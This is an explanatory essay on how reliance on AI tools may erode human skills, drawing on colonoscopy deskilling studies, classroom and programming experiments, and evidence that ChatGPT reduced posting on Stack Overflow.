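Suppose a hospital's AI assistant suggests 1,000 doses a year, 20 of them wrong, and a pharmacist checks them all. While she still works out doses herself, she catches 80% of the mistakes. After some years of only approving suggestions, she catches 20%.

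| | Wrong suggestions | Missed while in practice | Missed when out of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| Year with many unusual patients | 150 | 30 | 120 |

In an ordinary year, her loss of skill lowers the share of correct doses from 99.6% to 98.4%, and the hospital may well not notice. In the year with many unusual patients, it lowers the share from 97% to 88%.

A better assistant would give her even less practice. She has 20 mistakes a year to find, but an assistant that made one mistake in 1,000 would leave her only one. Airport screeners have the same problem because weapons in luggage are very rare. Some airport X-ray machines occasionally add the image of a weapon to a harmless bag, and the screener learns at once whether she missed it. A hospital could likewise add wrong doses to the pharmacist's queue, as long as its software kept them from reaching patients.

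Qazinform's *AI tools may weaken professional skills over time, studies suggest* mentions a study of accountants who had relied on automated software for more than a decade. By the time they lost the software, many had forgotten how to do some routine tasks.

### Colonoscopy with and without AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling by AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish clinics. In late 2021 the clinics introduced a program that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and they used it for some examinations but not others, depending on the date.

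The researchers compared only examinations done without the program, 795 from the three months before its introduction and 648 from the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This was an observational study, so something else may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the time this freed to see more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, 74% more than in the first. The doctors may have been more hurried and their patients different. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex didn't remove the fall, but the researchers didn't know why doctors had referred more than a third of the patients.

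Chance may also have played a part. The two clinics with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, which would happen if luck had raised their early figures. The fall was also much larger among the five female endoscopists, whose rate went from 37.5% to 22.4%, than among the 14 men, whose rate went from 25.2% to 22.4%. If each group had kept its earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients, and the five women would have found about two-thirds of those.

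With the program switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, still below the 28.4% they found before they had it. They may have become less careful in general, or the patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues point out that if the doctors had become less careful, trials that compare examinations with and without AI may exaggerate its benefits, because the doctors in the comparison group are doing worse than they used to.

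Even if the program did cause the fall, three months seems too short for doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues, in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when a program was marking polyps. Inattention can be as dangerous for a patient as lost skill, but a doctor can probably recover from it much faster.

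#### Later studies

Two later studies found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed endoscopists for three years at a Japanese centre where half of the examination rooms had an AI program. In the rooms without it, doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving, and those who started with low rates didn't change significantly. The *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports that the study covered 53 endoscopists and 4,712 colonoscopies.

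Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, had 13 Norwegian endoscopists work without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
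| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The program helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found that neither group did significantly better or worse after having the program than before. But the inexperienced doctors' third phase came on average 17 months after their first, so ordinary learning could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in that phase.

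Pedersen and colleagues suggest that they found no decline because they tested doctors after taking the program away, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. The Japanese study makes this explanation less convincing. Doctors there also had the program in some rooms but not others, and for much longer, yet their unaided detection rate did not fall.

The size of the polyps counted may explain more. Budzyń and colleagues counted adenomas of any size, while Pedersen and colleagues ignored polyps under 5 millimetres, which an inattentive doctor is most likely to miss. In the Polish study, the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed (0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after). All the results would fit if the program made some doctors less attentive to small growths. This is a guess, though, and in a reply to critics Budzyń and colleagues called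 their study hypothesis-generating.

A doctor would be unlikely to notice such a decline from her own results. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, she would need about 820 unaided examinations before the decline and 820 after. The Polish endoscopists averaged 42 in three months, so one of them would take about five years to complete each set of 820.

### Learning a skill with AI

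Students and trainees face a different risk, because they may never acquire the skill. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested this with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. According to PsyPost, the experiment ran over four 90-minute mathematics sessions in about fifty classrooms. The pupils practised problems and then sat an exam without help. One group practised with textbooks and notes. Another used GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third used GPT Tutor, which teachers had helped to design and which gave hints instead of answers.

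During practice, pupils with GPT Base scored 48% higher than those with textbooks, and pupils with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the textbook group, and the GPT Tutor group did about as well as the textbook group. The pupils who had used GPT Base didn't think they had learned less.

Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils used GPT Base as a crutch. But GPT Base also got about half of the problems wrong, while GPT Tutor had the correct solutions in its instructions, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of having to work out the answers from the benefit of getting better help. Even the pupils who used GPT Tutor ended up no better at mathematics than those who used a textbook, despite scoring far higher in practice.

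*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a similar experiment with 52 mostly junior software engineers, who were asked to write two pieces of code using Trio, a Python library new to them. Half had an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the engineers with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, which is the skill people need to check what an AI system writes. The group without AI had some practice at this, because they had run into more errors while working and had to fix them.

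The assistant didn't save much time either. The newsletter Engineer's Codex gives median times of about 19.5 minutes with it and 23 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

The engineers used the assistant in six ways. Three of these went with average quiz scores below 40%:

- handing over the whole task
- starting out alone but handing over more and more
- repeatedly asking the assistant to fix or check the code

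The other three went with averages of 65% or more:

- having the assistant write the code, then asking questions until they understood it
- asking for explanations along with the code
- asking only about concepts, and writing the code and fixing the errors themselves

The engineers who asked only about concepts were also faster than everyone except those who handed over the whole task. Anthropic, where Shen and Tamkin did the research, says the participants who learned more used the assistant to build their understanding as well as to produce code. But only two to seven people used each pattern, and they chose it themselves. Better programmers may simply have preferred to ask about concepts.

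### Does weighing the answer protect expertise?

Lange hopes that experts who weigh an AI's answers against their own reasons will keep their expertise. The programming experiment gives this some support, because the people who kept thinking about the code learned more than those who left it to the AI. But nobody seems to have tested his claim directly, and there are two reasons to doubt that weighing answers is enough to preserve expertise.

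The program used by the Polish endoscopists drew boxes around suspicious spots, and the doctors decided whether each one was a growth. This gave them practice in judging marked spots, but less practice in finding unmarked ones. Similarly, a lawyer who reviews an AI's list of arguments practises assessing arguments, but not thinking of missing ones. People who want to keep the ability to find something have to keep looking for it themselves.

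Lange's own rule also gives people little to weigh most of the time, because they should defer unless one of his four conditions applies, such as having new evidence. A doctor could check for all four without making a diagnosis herself. She would get better at noticing when to distrust the system, which is useful, but after some years she might have few medical reasons of her own to weigh against its answer.

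So Lange's claim seems right only if the expert works out her own answer in at least some cases before she sees the system's. In a letter about the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend that hospitals schedule periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off, and that they measure doctors' performance with and without AI separately. One doctor's figures take years to become informative, so a hospital would have to pool results from many doctors or test doctors on recorded examinations for which it already knows the correct findings.

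### Skills that people can afford to lose

Few adults can still do long division quickly, and it hardly matters. In Rosenbluth's *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*, the physician Robert Wachter asks whether deskilling matters in medicine either. Eighteenth-century doctors examined the heart and lungs without a stethoscope. Many doctors today would struggle to do that, and nobody wants them to relearn how.

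Van de Sande and colleagues prefer to call the change "skill reallocation". An endoscopist who no longer has to search every frame for growths can pay more attention to exposing the whole surface of the bowel and deciding what to do about the growths she finds. Losing an old skill may be acceptable if patients end up with fewer cancers. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre worried, however, that a biased AI could make mistakes on a massive scale if nobody supervises it.

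The gastroenterologist Omer Ahmad, whom Rosenbluth also quotes, thinks AI differs from earlier tools because it needs human supervision over the long term. Unlike a stethoscope, an AI program may do worse as the world changes, because its developers trained it on data from a particular period.

### Which skills to keep

In Lenharo's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026), the information scientist Kevin Crowston hopes that awareness of deskilling will make people think about which skills they want to maintain. One way to decide is to ask when people would miss a skill. They may miss it when the system is wrong, when they can't use the system, or when they need the skill to learn another one. Otherwise, they will miss at most the pleasure of using it.

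Someone who divides 4,812 by 12 on a calculator should get 401. If she types an extra zero and gets 4,010, she needs to know that 4,800 divided by 12 is 400 to notice the mistake, but she doesn't need to know long division. The skill worth keeping here is estimation. People need enough skill to catch a system's likely mistakes, which is often less than the skill the system replaced. If there is a good independent check, such as Lean for mathematical proofs, they may not need even that.

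**Acting without the system.** The United States Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the 1990s and brought it back in 2015, partly because an enemy could disable the satellites or computers that ships rely on. How much losing a skill matters depends on how long people could wait for the system to be restored and how long they would take to relearn the skill. A person with a textbook can relearn long division in an afternoon, but a surgeon whose software fails mid-operation can't stop to practise. Only enough people to cover an emergency need to keep such a skill, so a ship needs just a few navigators who can use a sextant.

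**Training the next experts.** Bainbridge noticed that the operators who supervised automated plants in the 1980s had learned their skills by running the plants by hand, which later operators would never do. Junior lawyers and programmers may also miss the practice their seniors had. People in these jobs have usually learned to judge contracts and code by writing many bad examples themselves, and AI can now do much of that writing. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* uses the term "never-skilling" for the failure of trainees to develop sound clinical thinking because AI has spared them the effort. A task can therefore be worth giving to trainees even if experts no longer do it, until somebody finds a quicker way to teach the same judgement.

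Finding growths without AI meets all of these criteria, at least for now. Programs miss some growths, clinics sometimes have to work without the programs, and a trainee has to learn what growths look like. Remembering standard doses of common drugs meets the criteria less clearly, because a doctor can look the doses up. She still needs to remember the danger of gentamicin, because otherwise she may not realise there is anything to look up.

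Most people who ask a chatbot about a will or a lease have no legal skill to lose. But they can get out of the habit of looking up the statute, comparing two sources or describing a problem fully, which is how people without legal training catch mistakes.

### When people stop sharing what they know

A person who asks a chatbot a question may save herself a lot of work, but nobody else can read the exchange. If she had asked on a public website, other people with the same problem could have read the answer, and developers could have used it to train their models. If enough people ask in private, the public knowledge that both people and AI systems draw on may shrink.

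Andrew Peterson's *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (2024) formally models a related worry. It represents all knowledge as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. Each person can pay full price to draw an idea from anywhere on the curve, pay less to draw one from an AI system, or do nothing. The AI system supplies only ideas from the middle. Public knowledge consists of the ideas people have recently drawn, and a person profits when their idea brings it closer to the true curve. People judge from past results which source is worth paying for.

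In the default version of the model, making AI 20% cheaper left public knowledge 2.3 times as far from the truth as it was without the discount. People chose the cheaper source, so fewer of them found rare ideas, and public knowledge narrowed towards common ones.

This shows how a choice that saves each person money can leave everyone with less to draw on. But the result depends heavily on the assumption that AI supplies only common ideas. That is no longer true in mathematics, as the new proofs in OpenAI's manuscripts show. The assumption is more plausible for facts that someone has to observe firsthand, such as which of two wells turns salty in August. The figure of 2.3 describes the model under its chosen settings and isn't a prediction about a real society.

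The best observational evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024), Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs compared Stack Overflow with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was then less useful. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity there had fallen by about 25% relative to the other sites.

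ChatGPT probably caused much of this fall, because many of the other possible causes would also have affected the comparison sites. The fall was also larger for the most widely used programming languages, which give a model the most text to learn from. If only trivial or repeated questions had disappeared, other users should have rated the remaining posts more highly, but the researchers found no significant change in quality.

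A drop in posting doesn't mean an equal drop in knowledge, though. Suppose a site receives 1,000 useful answers a year and a tenth of its stock goes out of date each year. The stock settles at 10,000 answers, where losses equal gains. If contributions fall by a quarter and stay there, the stock still holds nearly 9,000 answers after five years and eventually levels off at about 7,500. People would notice such a decline only slowly.

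Losing readers could make the decline worse, because people who answer questions for free often do it for readers and recognition, and may leave as the readers do. In *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (2024), Gordon Burtch, Dokyun Lee and Zhichen Chen also found a decline on Stack Overflow, but none in programmers' communities on Reddit. They suggest that stronger social ties kept people there.

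Neither study measured whether programmers now know less or whether models have become worse at programming. AI developers can also train models on new code, official documentation, and problems whose solutions a computer can check. Some of the missing knowledge is in chatbot conversation logs, where users explain what went wrong and which fix worked. Chatbot companies can learn from those logs if their terms allow it, but a programmer with the same problem can't read them.
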